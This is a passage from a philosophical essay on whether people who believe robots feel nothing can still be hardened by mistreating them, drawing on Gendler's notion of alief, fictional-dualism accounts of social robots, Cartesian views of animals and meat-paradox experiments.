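At Darling's workshop in Geneva, a woman took the batteries out of a robot dinosaur to spare it pain, although everyone there later agreed that it couldn't feel any. Her reaction may have been automatic, so that her belief couldn't prevent it. She may have been responding to an imagined character, as people do at the cinema. Or she may not have fully believed that the robot couldn't feel pain.

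The strength of the belief objection depends on which explanation is right. If people pity robots automatically, explicit beliefs don't determine their moral reactions, though they might still determine their habits. If people pity robots as they pity film characters, that pity might stay separate from what they feel for one another, as the objector hopes. If the woman only half believed that the dinosaur felt nothing, the objection may not fully apply to her.

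### Reactions that come before reflection

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. Measuring the lines corrects people's beliefs, but the lines still look unequal. A robot dog's yelp may work similarly. The listener knows the robot feels no pain, but the yelp still sounds like pain, and that is enough to make her wince.

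The comparison helps with a dispute over what people see in robots. Bartneck and colleagues wrote that people perceive even geometric shapes moving on a screen as alive. Flattery replies that the evidence doesn't support this if "perceive as" means something like "believe to be". But the phrase need not mean that, because someone can see the two lines as unequal while knowing they are equal.

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) calls the state behind such reactions an "alief", which links a representation of something with a feeling about it and a readiness to act. Surroundings or thoughts can trigger an alief without the person noticing, and it can conflict with what she believes. Gendler's opening example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim. Visitors believe that it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, yet many are frightened.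 A reporter saw one woman grip the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. On Gendler's account, these visitors also have an alief with roughly the content "Not a safe place to be!" Someone who winces at a robot dog's yelp might similarly have an alief along the lines of "hurt dog, poor thing, stop".

The psychologist Paul Rozin found that people who had just eaten a piece of fudge were reluctant to eat more of it in the shape of dog faeces. In another experiment, participants watched a researcher pour sugar into two bottles, then labelled one "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison" themselves. They were reluctant to taste a drink sweetened from the second bottle, though less so than people in an earlier study whose label read "sodium cyanide". Gendler argues that neither belief nor imagination can explain this, because participants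 believed there was no cyanide and the label invited them to imagine its absence. The word "cyanide" alone seems to have put them off. If so, a notice on a robot dog reading "this machine is not in pain" might reassure people less than intended.

Gendler also considers whether people in these cases are simply unsure. That is unlikely on the Skywalk, because anyone who seriously doubted its safety would stay off it. But nobody risks their life on the belief that a toy dinosaur feels nothing, so someone who spares it may just have doubts, as many adults do about machines in general.

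Díaz and Blatter's *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions* suggests why it can be useful to react to emotional expressions even when people know the emotion isn't real. The paper is about when people have reason to respond, though, rather than what causes them to. It treats emotional expressions partly as appeals, so that crying is a request for help and shouting is a warning to keep away. Often people have reason to respond whether or not the emotion is genuine. If engineers programmed a robot to frown and then attack the nearest person, anyone who saw it frown should back off, even if it wasn't angry. The same readiness to respond is misplaced with a whimpering robot dog, since nothing is worse off if people ignore it.

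### Could an automatic reaction harden?

Disbelief doesn't reliably prevent automatic pity, but an objector can still ask what happens when people override that pity. Gendler thinks aliefs depend on associations formed through people's own experience and that of their ancestors. In a note, she allows that someone who keeps acting against an alief may get used to doing so, until the hesitation fades. This closely resembles the hardening Kant described, but it's unclear how far the change would spread.

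One of her minor examples suggests it might not spread far. She sets her watch five minutes fast, and she hurries when she glances at it even though she knows it is wrong. Many people who try this trick learn to subtract the five minutes, but they don't do the same with the station clock. The owner of a robot dog might similarly learn to discount only its yelps.

Therapy for fear of heights suggests that when a reaction weakens in a setting someone believes is unreal, it can weaken elsewhere too. Some therapists have patients practise in virtual reality, on ledges the patients know don't exist, and many become less afraid of real heights. This counts against any general rule that disbelief stops habits from carrying over to other settings, but it doesn't show that pity behaves like fear. The patients also want the change to spread, whereas people who kick robots presumably don't.

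Gendler ends by endorsing Aristotle's view that people must bring their habits into line with their considered beliefs to live well. To someone who is sure that robots feel nothing, this sounds like advice to stop pitying them. A defender of the Indirect Robots Argument would advise that person to keep pitying robots. Gendler's advice is safe only if people can stop pitying robots without coming to pity one another less.

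### Is alief a single thing?

Miyazono notes in *Aliefs and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the notion of alief is controversial, citing critics such as Bayne and Hattiangadi (2013) and Currie and Ichino (2012). One worry is that the word merely labels a bundle of familiar states. A visitor to the Skywalk sees a drop, feels afraid and gets ready to step back, and psychologists already have words for all of these. Gendler anticipates this worry and answers that needing three terms to describe a state doesn't make it three states. She suggests that such clusters may be more basic than beliefs and desires, which might develop out of them.

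Another criticism is that it is unclear what an alief contains. If its content can be true or false, such as "this bottle holds poison", it looks much like a belief that the person hasn't acknowledged. If it is only a string of associations, it is hard to see why she would avoid this particular bottle instead of just thinking about poison. On the first view, someone who winces at a robot's treatment would have an unacknowledged belief that the robot is hurt. An objector might then say that belief governed her reaction after all, but the objection depends on her explicit belief, and this would be a different one.

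Albahari (2014) takes a middle position, accepting that aliefs exist but using them to explain less than Gendler does. This seems wise, because some of Gendler's evidence has not held up. She relied on experiments in which subtle hints changed behaviour, including one in which people walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age. She considered the basic phenomenon established "beyond any reasonable doubt". But when Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking study in 2012 with automatic timing, they found no slowing, and other researchers have failed to reproduce several similar results. Neither the Skywalk and fudge examples nor Flattery's reply to the objection depends on those experiments. The reply requires only that lifelike behaviour can trigger reactions that persist despite disbelief.

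### Robots as characters

In another of Gendler's examples, a man called Charles watches a horror film about green slime and shrieks as it oozes towards the camera. She takes the example from Kendall Walton's 1978 article "Fearing Fictions", but Walton explains Charles's reaction differently. He thinks Charles is playing a game of make-believe, like children who agree that tree stumps are bears and run away from them screaming. The stumps are props, so a child who comes across one has met a bear in the game, and the film is a prop for Charles in the same way. His heart really does pound, but Walton calls his state "quasi-fear" and holds that Charles is afraid of the slime only within the game.

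Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, applies a similar idea to machines. She argues that a social robot is a mechanical object on which people overlay a fictional character. A film gives viewers a largely finished character, while a child with a teddy bear has to invent one. Robots fall in between, because designers supply the movements and sounds and owners imagine the rest. Someone who pities a Roomba stuck under the sofa has imagined a character that wants to get out. Sweeney's book *Social Robots* (2023) develops this view and presents attachment to robots as a natural continuation of people's relationship to fiction.

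In a related account, *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023), Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argue that people understand a social robot as a depiction, much as they understand a puppet or a statue. A visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* can think about the marble, the carved figure or the young man who fought Goliath. Similarly, the owner of a robot dog can think about its motors, its performance or the dog it depicts. He can feel sorry for the depicted dog without supposing that the motors feel anything. His pity and his disbelief don't contradict each other because they are about different things.

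These accounts fit the Geneva workshop well, where people had named and dressed the dinosaurs. They also explain why most people there didn't want laws to protect robots, since hardly anyone wants laws to protect film characters. They fit Darling's panic over her own dinosaur less well, because she was showing a friend its sensor and wasn't obviously playing a game. Sweeney can reply that once people have imagined the character and the machine as one, they find it hard to separate them. But the less control people have over this, the more her account resembles Gendler's.

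Sweeney also recognises that people may dislike seeing a robot damaged for reasons that have nothing to do with its character. It is unpleasant to watch someone break the windows of a house, even one due for demolition. She cites Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2012), who proposed that the look and mechanics of a harmful action can be enough to put people off, whatever the result. This reaction would also be automatic, and it could make someone reluctant to hit a robot even if they weren't engaged in make-believe.

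On every account that compares robots with fiction, people can pity something they are sure feels nothing. These accounts help the objector only if that pity has little to do with how people treat one another. Much then depends on whether pity for a fictional character is ordinary pity. If Walton's treatment of fear also holds for pity, someone who ignores a whimpering robot may be suppressing only "quasi-pity". But Gendler cites psychological research suggesting that people's emotional mechanisms respond in largely the same way to real and imagined scenes. If so, someone who ignores the robot may be suppressing the same response they need with people.

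Comparing robots with fiction also does not settle whether the effects stay within the fiction. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates warns that people who indulge their pity at the theatre will find it harder to restrain when they themselves suffer. Modern critics of violent video games also think habits can spread from fiction to life. These claims may be wrong, but an objector would have to show that separately.

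### Does the distress linger?

Sweeney thinks people's distress about robots is short-lived. People may leave a cinema in tears and be laughing minutes later, and she writes that distress at seeing someone damage a robot "does not linger with us" as it would if the victim were alive. She offers no study comparing how long the two kinds of distress last. She also doubts that existing research demonstrates long-term effects, but few researchers seem to have looked for them. Bartneck, Yang and their colleagues recorded reactions during the session or straight afterwards, so they couldn't have detected distress that lasted for days.

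In her earlier paper, she makes a slightly different claim, that empathy for a robot "does not reasonably" lead to lasting distress. This might be true even if many people were upset for weeks, because their distress could be unreasonable.

One of Sweeney's own examples also counts against the comparison with fiction. The US military tested an insect-shaped robot that cleared landmines by setting them off, losing a leg each time. The colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it because he couldn't bear to watch the burned machine drag itself along on its last leg. Sweeney says that people's emotional reactions to fiction don't have real-life consequences. Nobody knows how long the colonel's distress lasted, but feeling sorry for the machine led him to stop a useful test.

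Most people who saw the video of Spot had probably stopped thinking about it by the evening, so Sweeney may well be right about typical cases. But this wouldn't answer Kant's worry, because people can harden without lasting distress, as Kant's butcher presumably did. If a man is upset for an hour after first hitting a robot, for a minute after the tenth time and not at all after the hundredth, his distress doesn't linger, but he may have hardened. The important question is whether he responds less to the next person he sees in pain.

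In a note, Flattery complains that the central claims of Sweeney's account are empirical and that she doesn't discuss this. The complaint is fair. She calls fictional dualism a metaphysical framework, but only psychologists can find out whether people really imagine characters onto vacuum cleaners, or whether their pity fades when they remind themselves that there is only a machine. (Flattery's claim that people are "wired" to respond to signs of sentience is just as empirical, though Flattery acknowledges that the argument depends on claims of this kind.)

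Sweeney could reply that she is partly recommending that people think of robots as machines with fictional overlays, and that she believes society can still choose how to classify them. A recommendation doesn't need evidence that people already follow it. But then it is reassuring only about people who do follow it, not about a man who kicks his robot every night and has never heard of fictional dualism. Even for those who follow it, it is reassuring only if thinking this way actually keeps their habits toward robots separate from their other habits.

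### Half believing it

It is also possible that the woman who removed the batteries didn't straightforwardly believe that the dinosaur felt nothing. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways characteristic of someone who believes it. A person who has some of these dispositions but lacks others is in between believing and not believing, and asking which she "really" does is like asking whether a man with thinning hair is really bald. Schwitzgebel rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that a belief is something stored in the mind, as if in a "Belief Box", so that a person either has it or doesn't.

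Schwitzgebel first discussed cases such as gradual forgetting, but he also applies the idea to people whose reactions conflict with what they say. One of his examples is a professor who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a Black student makes a clever remark. Similarly, the woman in Geneva said the robot felt nothing but briefly treated it as though it could suffer. How far she was from full disbelief depends on the rest of her behaviour. Her moment of tenderness hardly matters if she would happily have sold the dinosaur for parts the next day. But if she would have paid extra for a repairer who switched it off before opening it, her disbelief was much less complete.

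The belief objection claims that people believe robots can't feel and that this belief governs their reactions. Schwitzgebel's view shows that "belief" is ambiguous here. If a belief is what someone sincerely states, many adults do believe that robots can't feel, but some of them pity robots anyway, so the belief doesn't fully govern their reactions. If a belief includes the reactions themselves, the two naturally go together, but then anyone who pities a robot doesn't completely believe that it can't feel. An argument that uses the first meaning in one step and the second in the next is invalid.

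The view also poses a problem for Flattery, who criticises Bartneck for inferring from people's hesitation that they half believe a robot is alive. If hesitation is part of believing, the inference has some merit. It is still weak, because a moment's hesitation is slight evidence compared with years of leaving robots in cupboards without concern.

Gendler denies that her own cases involve in-between belief. A visitor to the Skywalk will say that the walkway is safe, bet on it and reason from it, and Gendler takes this to show that the visitor fully believes it. She also discusses the philosopher H. H. Price's notion of "half-belief". His example is a man who avoids walking under ladders but goes under one without a qualm when he might otherwise miss a train. By contrast, Gendler thinks she would still shudder on a glass bridge even if she had to cross it to rescue her child.

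This partly comes down to how people use the word "belief", since Schwitzgebel could accept all these facts about the visitor and still decline to say that she fully believes the walkway is safe. But whether a reaction disappears when the stakes rise is a question about behaviour. At the Geneva workshop, people still covered their eyes when sacrificing one robot was the only way to save the rest. Their discomfort survived the higher stakes, which is more like Gendler's shudder than Price's dash under the ladder. (A few more robot dinosaurs are hardly a child's life, however.)

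### Does hitting a robot have to stand for hitting someone?

Flattery draws from Sparrow the principle that harming a robot makes someone more likely to harm sentient beings only if the act represents harming one. Clark and Fischer's account makes this condition easier to meet. If a humanoid robot depicts a person, hitting it can naturally represent hitting a person. So an objector who explains people's pity for robots by treating robots as depictions can't easily add that violence against robots represents nothing.

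Sparrow himself compared sexual violence against a robot to an advertisement for the real thing, which works only if it refers to what it advertises. But an advertisement's meaning depends largely on what the public takes from it. Similarly, a man who burns an effigy of a politician in the town square is representing the politician, whatever he is thinking about. Flattery instead assumes that the representation must be in the mind of the person mistreating the robot. Only on that reading could someone avoid the danger by being careful about what he thinks.

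Flattery's dilemma was that people who deal with lifelike robots either represent sentient beings unconsciously or don't represent them at all. The principle is that there is no carry-over without representation. If a man who smashes a humanoid unconsciously represents a sentient being, the principle doesn't rule out carry-over, so Flattery's answer succeeds as a defence. But it doesn't show that his violence will carry over, because representation could be necessary for carry-over without being sufficient.

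Even if people don't represent sentient beings at all, their pity for robots can't refute a principle about how they later treat people. A recycling worker may feel sorry for each robot he dismantles without becoming rougher with his family.

Flattery's answer also treats all dealings with lifelike robots alike. The recycling worker seems very different from a man who gives a robot his ex-wife's name before he beats it, and the answer doesn't remove that difference. Sparrow's condition gives a reason to worry about the second man. It is more useful for telling such cases apart than for showing that people can safely mistreat robots in general.

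How much the condition excludes depends on what counts as representing. In Rozin's experiment, the label "not sodium cyanide" made people think of poison, although nobody believed the bottle contained any. A whimpering robot might likewise make even the recycling worker think of a hurt dog. If bringing something to mind counts as representing it, almost any harsh treatment of a lifelike robot meets the condition. If the act has to stand for an attack on someone, as burning an effigy does, the condition excludes a great deal, but then it needs evidence that only symbolic violence carries over. Neither Sparrow's comparison with advertising nor Flattery's reply provides that evidence.

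### How to tell the explanations apart

Suppose researchers ask people to hit a whimpering robot dog, and the people hesitate even though they sincerely say it feels nothing. The researchers could find out why by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the reaction is automatic | If people respond to a character | If people half believe it can feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the robot and keep it still | Most of the reluctance disappears | Some remains, because people can still imagine the character | Some remains, because they still suspect it can suffer |
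| Remove its name and life story | Little change | Reluctance falls | Little change, unless the story affected their belief |
| Show people the program that produces the whimper | Little change | Reluctance falls while they think about the machine | Reluctance falls for good if the program convinces them |
| Let them pay in private to have it switched off before someone else breaks it out of sight | Few pay | Few pay | More pay |

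Darling panicked even though she knew how the dinosaur was programmed, which fits the automatic explanation. People showed more empathy for Hexbugs that had a life story, which fits the comparison with fiction but would also fit a change in their beliefs. Evidence from the private payment would be especially helpful, because people seldom pay to spare a film character and don't flinch at a whimper they can't hear.

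The results might support more than one explanation. Someone could flinch automatically at the first whimper, then imagine a character for the robot, and after a month with it no longer be quite sure that it feels nothing. Researchers would therefore need to record what each person believes before and after the experiment, and to measure the first second of the reaction separately from the rest.

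To learn about habits, researchers would have to repeat the treatment. Suppose a man hits the same robot dog every day until he stops wincing. The researchers could then give him an identical robot with a new name and story. If his pity returned, he had probably stopped caring only about the first character. They could also play him a recording of a dog in pain and tell him truthfully that the dog was real. If he winced less than he had before the experiment, while people who had spent the same weeks playing gently with the robot reacted as strongly as ever, then his habit would have spread to real dogs even though he believed the robot could not feel.

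## Have beliefs about animal sentience governed how people treat animals?

According to the belief objection, cruelty to dogs can make people crueller to one another because the people who hurt dogs believe that dogs feel pain. If beliefs affect behaviour this much, the many people in history who denied that animals feel should have hurt them easily, and the many who thought animals do feel should have held back or at least found it hard.

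### Descartes's animal machines

The most famous denial of animal sentience came from René Descartes, who argued in the seventeenth century that an animal's body is a machine made by God. He took an interest in the moving statues in royal fountains, such as a Neptune that threatened visitors with its trident when they stepped on a hidden button. He thought that complicated movements don't prove that a statue or a dog has a mind.

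Scholars disagree about whether Descartes also thought that dogs feel nothing. Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, argues that he denied animals thought, language and self-consciousness, but not feeling. For Descartes, being a machine couldn't rule out feeling, because he thought the human body was a machine too. In 1649 he wrote to the philosopher Henry More that he denied sensation to no animal, "in so far as it depends on a bodily organ". He also wrote that a magpie trained with titbits to say good-day was expressing its hope of eating. Cottingham admits that Descartes's wider philosophy leaves no room for such feelings, because it divides the world into thinking minds and matter, and counts animals as matter.

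Harrison (1992), in *Descartes on Animals*, replies that the phrase about bodily organs is crucial. Descartes thought that organs could register things without any awareness, as a sleepwalker's eyes do. An animal's fear would then be only its body getting ready to run. In a 1640 letter, Descartes wrote that animals have the outward movements that go with pain in humans, but not pain itself. But he also told More that nobody can prove animals lack thought, since the human mind can't reach into their hearts, and Harrison concludes that Descartes was "cautiously agnostic".

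Harrison's reading is probably better, because it makes sense of both letters. However, part of his evidence is that Descartes doted on a little dog called Monsieur Grat and took it for walks, which Harrison thinks a man who considered dogs unfeeling machines would not have done. Here Harrison assumes that people's treatment of animals follows their beliefs about animal feeling, which is the claim in dispute. People who are sure their Roomba feels nothing still name it and worry when it gets stuck. Descartes could likewise have been sure that Monsieur Grat felt nothing and still enjoyed the dog's company.

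### The dogs of Port-Royal

Some of Descartes's followers were less cautious than he was. The priest and philosopher Nicolas Malebranche firmly denied that animals feel. According to Harrison, he and nearly all the doctrine's other seventeenth-century defenders pointed out that it cleared God of blame for the suffering of innocent creatures. So they had a reason to want the doctrine to be true that was unrelated to how they treated animals.

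Two stories about such men have become famous. Nicolas Fontaine, who lived among the religious community of Port-Royal, near Paris, wrote that its Cartesians beat dogs with complete indifference and made fun of anyone who pitied the dogs. They said the animals were clocks and their cries were only the noise of a spring. By his account, they also nailed animals to boards by the paws and cut them open to watch the blood circulate. In the other story, the writer Bernard de Fontenelle visited Malebranche and saw him kick a pregnant dog that had come to his feet. Fontenelle cried out in pity, and Malebranche answered that the dog felt nothing.

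Neither story is strong evidence. Fontaine died in 1709, and his memoirs came out in the 1730s, many decades after the events. He knew the community well, but he was writing from memory and plainly disapproved. Nicolas Trublet published the story about Malebranche in a 1761 book about Fontenelle, 46 years after Malebranche's death. At best, Trublet was repeating what an old man had told him about a visit long before.

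If the stories are true, they suit the objector. The dogs yelped as any dog would, and men who thought the yelps meant nothing apparently felt no pity. But both stories describe people who had held the doctrine for some time, and neither describes the first dog they hurt. They may have felt pity at first and lost it with practice, as Kant would have expected. The stories also don't say how these men treated other people, so they can't show that disbelief kept the cruelty from spreading. (Fontenelle's cry doesn't help Flattery either. He had mocked the idea of animal machines in print, so his pity wasn't that of a disbeliever.)

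Other believers in the doctrine were kind to animals. Harrison mentions the poet Louis Racine, who defended it enthusiastically and was devoted to dogs. John Norris, Descartes's leading English disciple, thought that reason favoured denying all perception to animals, but he still asked people to treat them kindly in case reason was mistaken. An objector can easily account for Norris, because his kindness came from his remaining doubt. Racine is harder to explain, unless he loved his dogs the way some people love objects they believe can't feel.

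The blog post *Roger du Plessis gives Antoine Arnaud the What-For* retells another Port-Royal anecdote, in which a duke who rejected the doctrine told the philosopher Antoine Arnauld about his two kitchen dogs. The dogs took turns working the wheel that turned the roasting spit. One day one of them hid in the attic to avoid its turn, and the other led people there and scolded it fiercely. "Are these clocks?" the duke asked, and Arnauld laughed. The duke evidently thought his dogs had a sense of fairness, yet he kept them turning the spit.

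Experimenters could also believe that animals felt pain and still inflict it. In 1664 the English scientist Robert Hooke cut open a living dog's chest and kept the dog alive by pumping air into its lungs with bellows. He wrote to Robert Boyle that he was unlikely to do it again because of the torture to the animal. His belief that the dog was suffering clearly troubled him and may have delayed him, but three years later he repeated the experiment in front of the Royal Society. Harrison leaves open whether Descartes's theory encouraged vivisection, and observes that most vivisectors seem not to have needed the theory.

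### Doubting pain in the laboratory and the operating theatre

A more recent form of disbelief in animal pain affected far more animals. In *The Unheeded Cry* (1989), the philosopher Bernard Rollin describes how twentieth-century scientists came to treat animal pain as something no serious researcher should discuss. Behaviourist psychologists had taught that science should deal only with what people can observe, and nobody can observe another creature's pain. Researchers therefore often gave animals nothing for pain after surgery. Rollin searched in the early 1980s for published work on pain relief for laboratory animals and found almost none. He also reports that vets castrated horses using succinylcholine, a drug that paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain.

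Rollin pointed out that scientists were meanwhile testing painkillers on animals to learn how the drugs would work in people. That would be odd if they seriously thought that animals felt no pain. Their disbelief seems to have been partly a rule about what a scientist may say, and it isn't clear that all of them sincerely believed that a dog feels nothing. So Rollin's account shows that an official doctrine can make harm routine, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of sincere disbelief.

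Doctors held similar doubts about human babies. Until the mid-1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with a muscle relaxant and little or no anaesthetic. Many doctors thought a newborn's nervous system was too immature for pain, or that the baby wouldn't remember it. In 1985 surgeons in Washington, D.C., operated on the heart of a premature baby, Jeffrey Lawson, after giving him a drug that paralysed him but didn't dull pain. His mother found out later and made the case public. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a trial with 16 premature babies undergoing heart surgery. All received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and half also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The babies who got no fentanyl had much larger surges of stress hormones and more complications afterwards. Proper anaesthesia for newborns became standard over the following years.

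Concern for safety, as well as a new belief about pain, could explain why doctors changed what they did once they had evidence of babies' pain. They had withheld anaesthetics partly for fear that the drugs would kill fragile babies, and the trial suggested that pain relief made surgery safer. Even a doctor who had always thought that newborns felt pain would have had that reason to change.

The paralysing drugs make these cases even harder to interpret, because a horse on succinylcholine can't struggle and a baby on a muscle relaxant can't cry. An objector would attribute the surgeons' calm to disbelief in the patient's pain, while Flattery would attribute it to the patient's stillness. Circumcision is more informative because doctors commonly performed it on newborn boys without anaesthetic, and those babies screamed. Most of the doctors carried on, which suggests that belief or habit can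 override even a very strong sign of pain, but doesn't show whether they had to suppress any pity.

### Carruthers on misplaced sympathy

In "Brute Experience" (1989), the philosopher Peter Carruthers reached a conclusion about animals similar to the one people attribute to Descartes, but for a different reason. He argued that an experience is conscious only if the creature that has it can think about it. A driver who is planning his weekend may steer round a parked lorry without noticing it. He must see the lorry to avoid it, but he isn't conscious of seeing it. Carruthers argued that all of an animal's experiences are like this, because animals can't think about their own mental states. In his view, a dog with a broken leg has a pain that makes it limp and whine, but the pain doesn't feel like anything to the dog.

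Carruthers concluded that people have no rational reason to sympathize with the dog's pain, and that they ought to spend money on relieving human pain instead. Few philosophers accepted this. Some objected that newborn babies can't think about their own experiences either, so the same reasoning seems to imply that their pain is unconscious too.

Carruthers was making a claim about when sympathy is appropriate, but the belief objection depends on when people actually feel it. He assumed that people do sympathise with injured dogs, since he argued that they were mistaken to do so. A reader convinced by his argument might still wince at a limping dog, and would then be in the same position as Darling with her robot dinosaur. So even if Carruthers was right about dogs, his argument gives such a reader a reason to ignore his pity, but no reason to expect that it will disappear or that he can ignore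 it safely.

Carruthers later softened his view. In "Sympathy and Subjectivity" (1999), he argued that sympathy for an animal can be appropriate even if none of its experiences are conscious, because it still has desires that others can frustrate. On this view, someone could be certain that an animal isn't sentient and still have reason to feel sorry for it.

### The meat paradox

Most people think animals can feel, and they dislike cruelty to animals, yet they eat them. Psychologists call this the meat paradox, and some have tested whether people deal with it by coming to think that animals have less mental capacity.

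Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave people either dried beef or nuts, then asked them about animals in general and about a cow. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef only indirectly reduced people's estimate of the cow's capacity to suffer, so the experiment is better evidence that eating meat changes people's concern for animals than that it changes their beliefs about animals' capacity to suffer.

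Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) tested beliefs more directly in *Don't Mind Meat?*. In their first study, 63 Australian students who ate meat rated 32 animals, from houseflies to gorillas, on ten mental capacities such as fear, pain and planning. The more mind the students saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). An objector would expect this if people spare animals they think have richer minds. But people could also see less mind in pigs than in dogs because they eat pigs.

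Two further experiments tested whether the use of an animal affects beliefs about its mind. In one, 66 meat-eating students read about a cow and a sheep, one of which would spend its time grazing while the other would be slaughtered and sold as meat in supermarkets, and rated the minds of both. In the other, students rated the mind of a cow or a sheep and later agreed to take part in a tasting. They wrote an essay on how meat gets from the farm to the shop, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them. Some expected to taste the meat and others the apples. While the experimenter fetched plates, they rated the mind of the animal whose meat was on the table.

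Other researchers have since repeated parts of this work. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reran the grazing and abattoir comparison with 959 American meat eaters. *Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) used a similar comparison with 311 Americans, who first chose a meat dish to cook that week. All the ratings of mind run from 1 to 7.

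| Experiment | Grazing, or before the tasting | Bound for slaughter, or just before the tasting | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, abattoir | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 |
| Bastian and colleagues, expecting meat | 4.31 | 4.03 | 0.28 |
| Bastian and colleagues, expecting apples | 4.40 | 4.38 | 0.02 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, abattoir | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, slaughter | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 |

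The effect seems to be real. In the original abattoir experiment, everyone rated the animal bound for slaughter last, so boredom might have lowered their ratings, but Tan and colleagues varied the order and the ratings still fell. The effect is also small, and nobody came close to Malebranche's view that animals feel nothing. The ratings average 15 or 18 capacities, including hearing and planning as well as pain, so a student could have rated the cow lower on planning while remaining just as sure that it felt pain.

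The reason the ratings fall is less clear. Bastian and colleagues think that people deny minds to animals to avoid feeling bad about eating them. In the tasting experiment, people whose ratings fell more reported slightly fewer negative feelings. Tan and colleagues looked for the same link and didn't find it, although across their studies people who were more committed to eating meat lowered their ratings more.

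People may play down an animal's capacity to suffer even when they have little to feel guilty about. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) told 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, a country none of them had visited. Some read that local people ate the animal, either after hunting it or after finding it knocked out of a tree by a storm. Others read nothing about food. Those who read that it was eaten rated it as less able to suffer, whether or not anyone had killed it, even though they weren't going to eat it themselves. Bratanova and colleagues suggest that calling an animal food draws attention to its taste and away from its capacity to suffer. Calling a lifelike robot equipment might have a similar effect.

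### Does believing in animal minds change what people do?

Jacobs and colleagues found that participants who saw more mind in animals were only slightly less willing to eat them than other participants were. The correlation was −0.06, much weaker than we would expect if belief governed conduct. Beliefs about animal minds accounted for less than half a percent of the differences in people's willingness to eat the animals. These beliefs were more closely related to how bad people said they would feel about eating the animals, but still accounted for only about 6% of the differences.

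This comparison is somewhat unfair to the objector because the study left out vegetarians and vegans, and so missed anyone whose beliefs had already stopped them eating meat. Bratanova and colleagues cite research by Bilewicz, Imhoff and Drogosz (2011), who found that vegetarians attribute richer mental and emotional lives to farm animals than meat eaters do. *Animals Like Us*, an article on reducing beef consumption, reports that people who eat more meat tend to credit animals with less capacity for experience. Surveys like these can't show whether the belief or the diet comes first. Thinking that pigs are clever may lead someone to give up pork, but giving up pork may also make her feel freer to admit that they are clever.

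According to *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye*, meat eaters' attitudes to farm animals are less warm than other people's but still positive on average, and only a tiny proportion resolve the conflict by changing their diet. Persuasion has little effect. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* pools attempts to get people to eat fewer animal products and finds an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations. (Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy* puts the number of sufficiently rigorous studies at 41.) Many of these attempts appealed to health or the environment, so they don't specifically test the effect of coming to believe that animals suffer.

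People can also keep a belief and avoid thinking about it. *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics* describes how shoppers come to treat meat and animals as unrelated, partly because shops sell meat without heads, hair or eyes. Nozick relied on people keeping a distinction in mind as they act, but shoppers can easily stop thinking about where meat comes from, even though they know.

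However, a diner doesn't hear the pig, just as a surgeon doesn't hear a paralysed baby. Flattery implies that people will feel little pity over a packet of bacon whatever they believe about pigs. Darling makes a related point about fish in *Do we love robots more than animals?* People kill about a trillion fish a year with little public concern. She argues that animals' relationships with people and likeness to humans do more to protect them than any theory about their inner lives. She gives the example of people rallying to save whales after learning that they sing. But the song might have moved people because it is beautiful, which involves no belief about whales' minds, or because it suggested that whales have minds worth hearing from.

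### When belief follows use

Some people hurt animals they believe are sentient, but this doesn't refute the belief objection. Kant's argument is about such people, and Hooke, for example, may have hardened as Kant feared. His letter shows that he felt pity, which he overcame three years later.

The meat experiments are more awkward for the objector, because they suggest that people adjust their beliefs to suit what they are doing. The study of robots in radioactive mines suggested something similar about machines. Imagine a slaughterhouse worker who hates his first week, tells himself that pigs hardly feel anything, and after a year sincerely believes it. If explicit belief governs habits, his new belief should protect him from being hardened by the work, and the people around him should have less to fear than they did in his first week, whereas Kant would have said that he was now fully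 hardened.

An objector could answer that this worker is wrong to believe that pigs feel nothing, whereas someone who believes the same of a robot is right. But on the belief version of the objection, the two beliefs should affect habits in the same way if people hold them equally firmly, whether or not they are true.

A better answer is that the slaughterhouse worker reached his belief by arguing himself out of pity, and that doing so hardened him. This is plausible, and it distinguishes him from an engineer who has never felt anything for a robot. The difference is less clear with a man who winces the first time he kicks a robot dog and reminds himself that it is only a machine. That man held his belief before he felt any pity, and he doesn't have to deceive himself. But he is also using a belief to suppress a feeling, and if that is what hardened the worker, it may harden him too, even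 if he is sure that robots feel nothing.

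## Does harsh treatment of one kind of being carry over to another?

According to the belief objection, cruelty to dogs may make people crueller to one another, but cruelty to robots does not. Proof that cruelty to animals has this effect would not settle the dispute, since both sides can accept it. It would be more useful to know whether cruelty carries over less when people believe their victim feels nothing.

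### Cruelty to animals

People who abuse animals are more likely than others to hurt people. Flattery cites a 2014 review by the psychologist Eleonora Gullone as evidence for this. Arnold Arluke and colleagues (1999) compared 153 people in Massachusetts whom an animal protection society had prosecuted for abuse with 153 of their neighbours. They found that 37% of the abusers and 7% of the neighbours had committed violent offences against people. But the abusers were also more likely to have committed property offences (44%, compared with 11% of the neighbours).

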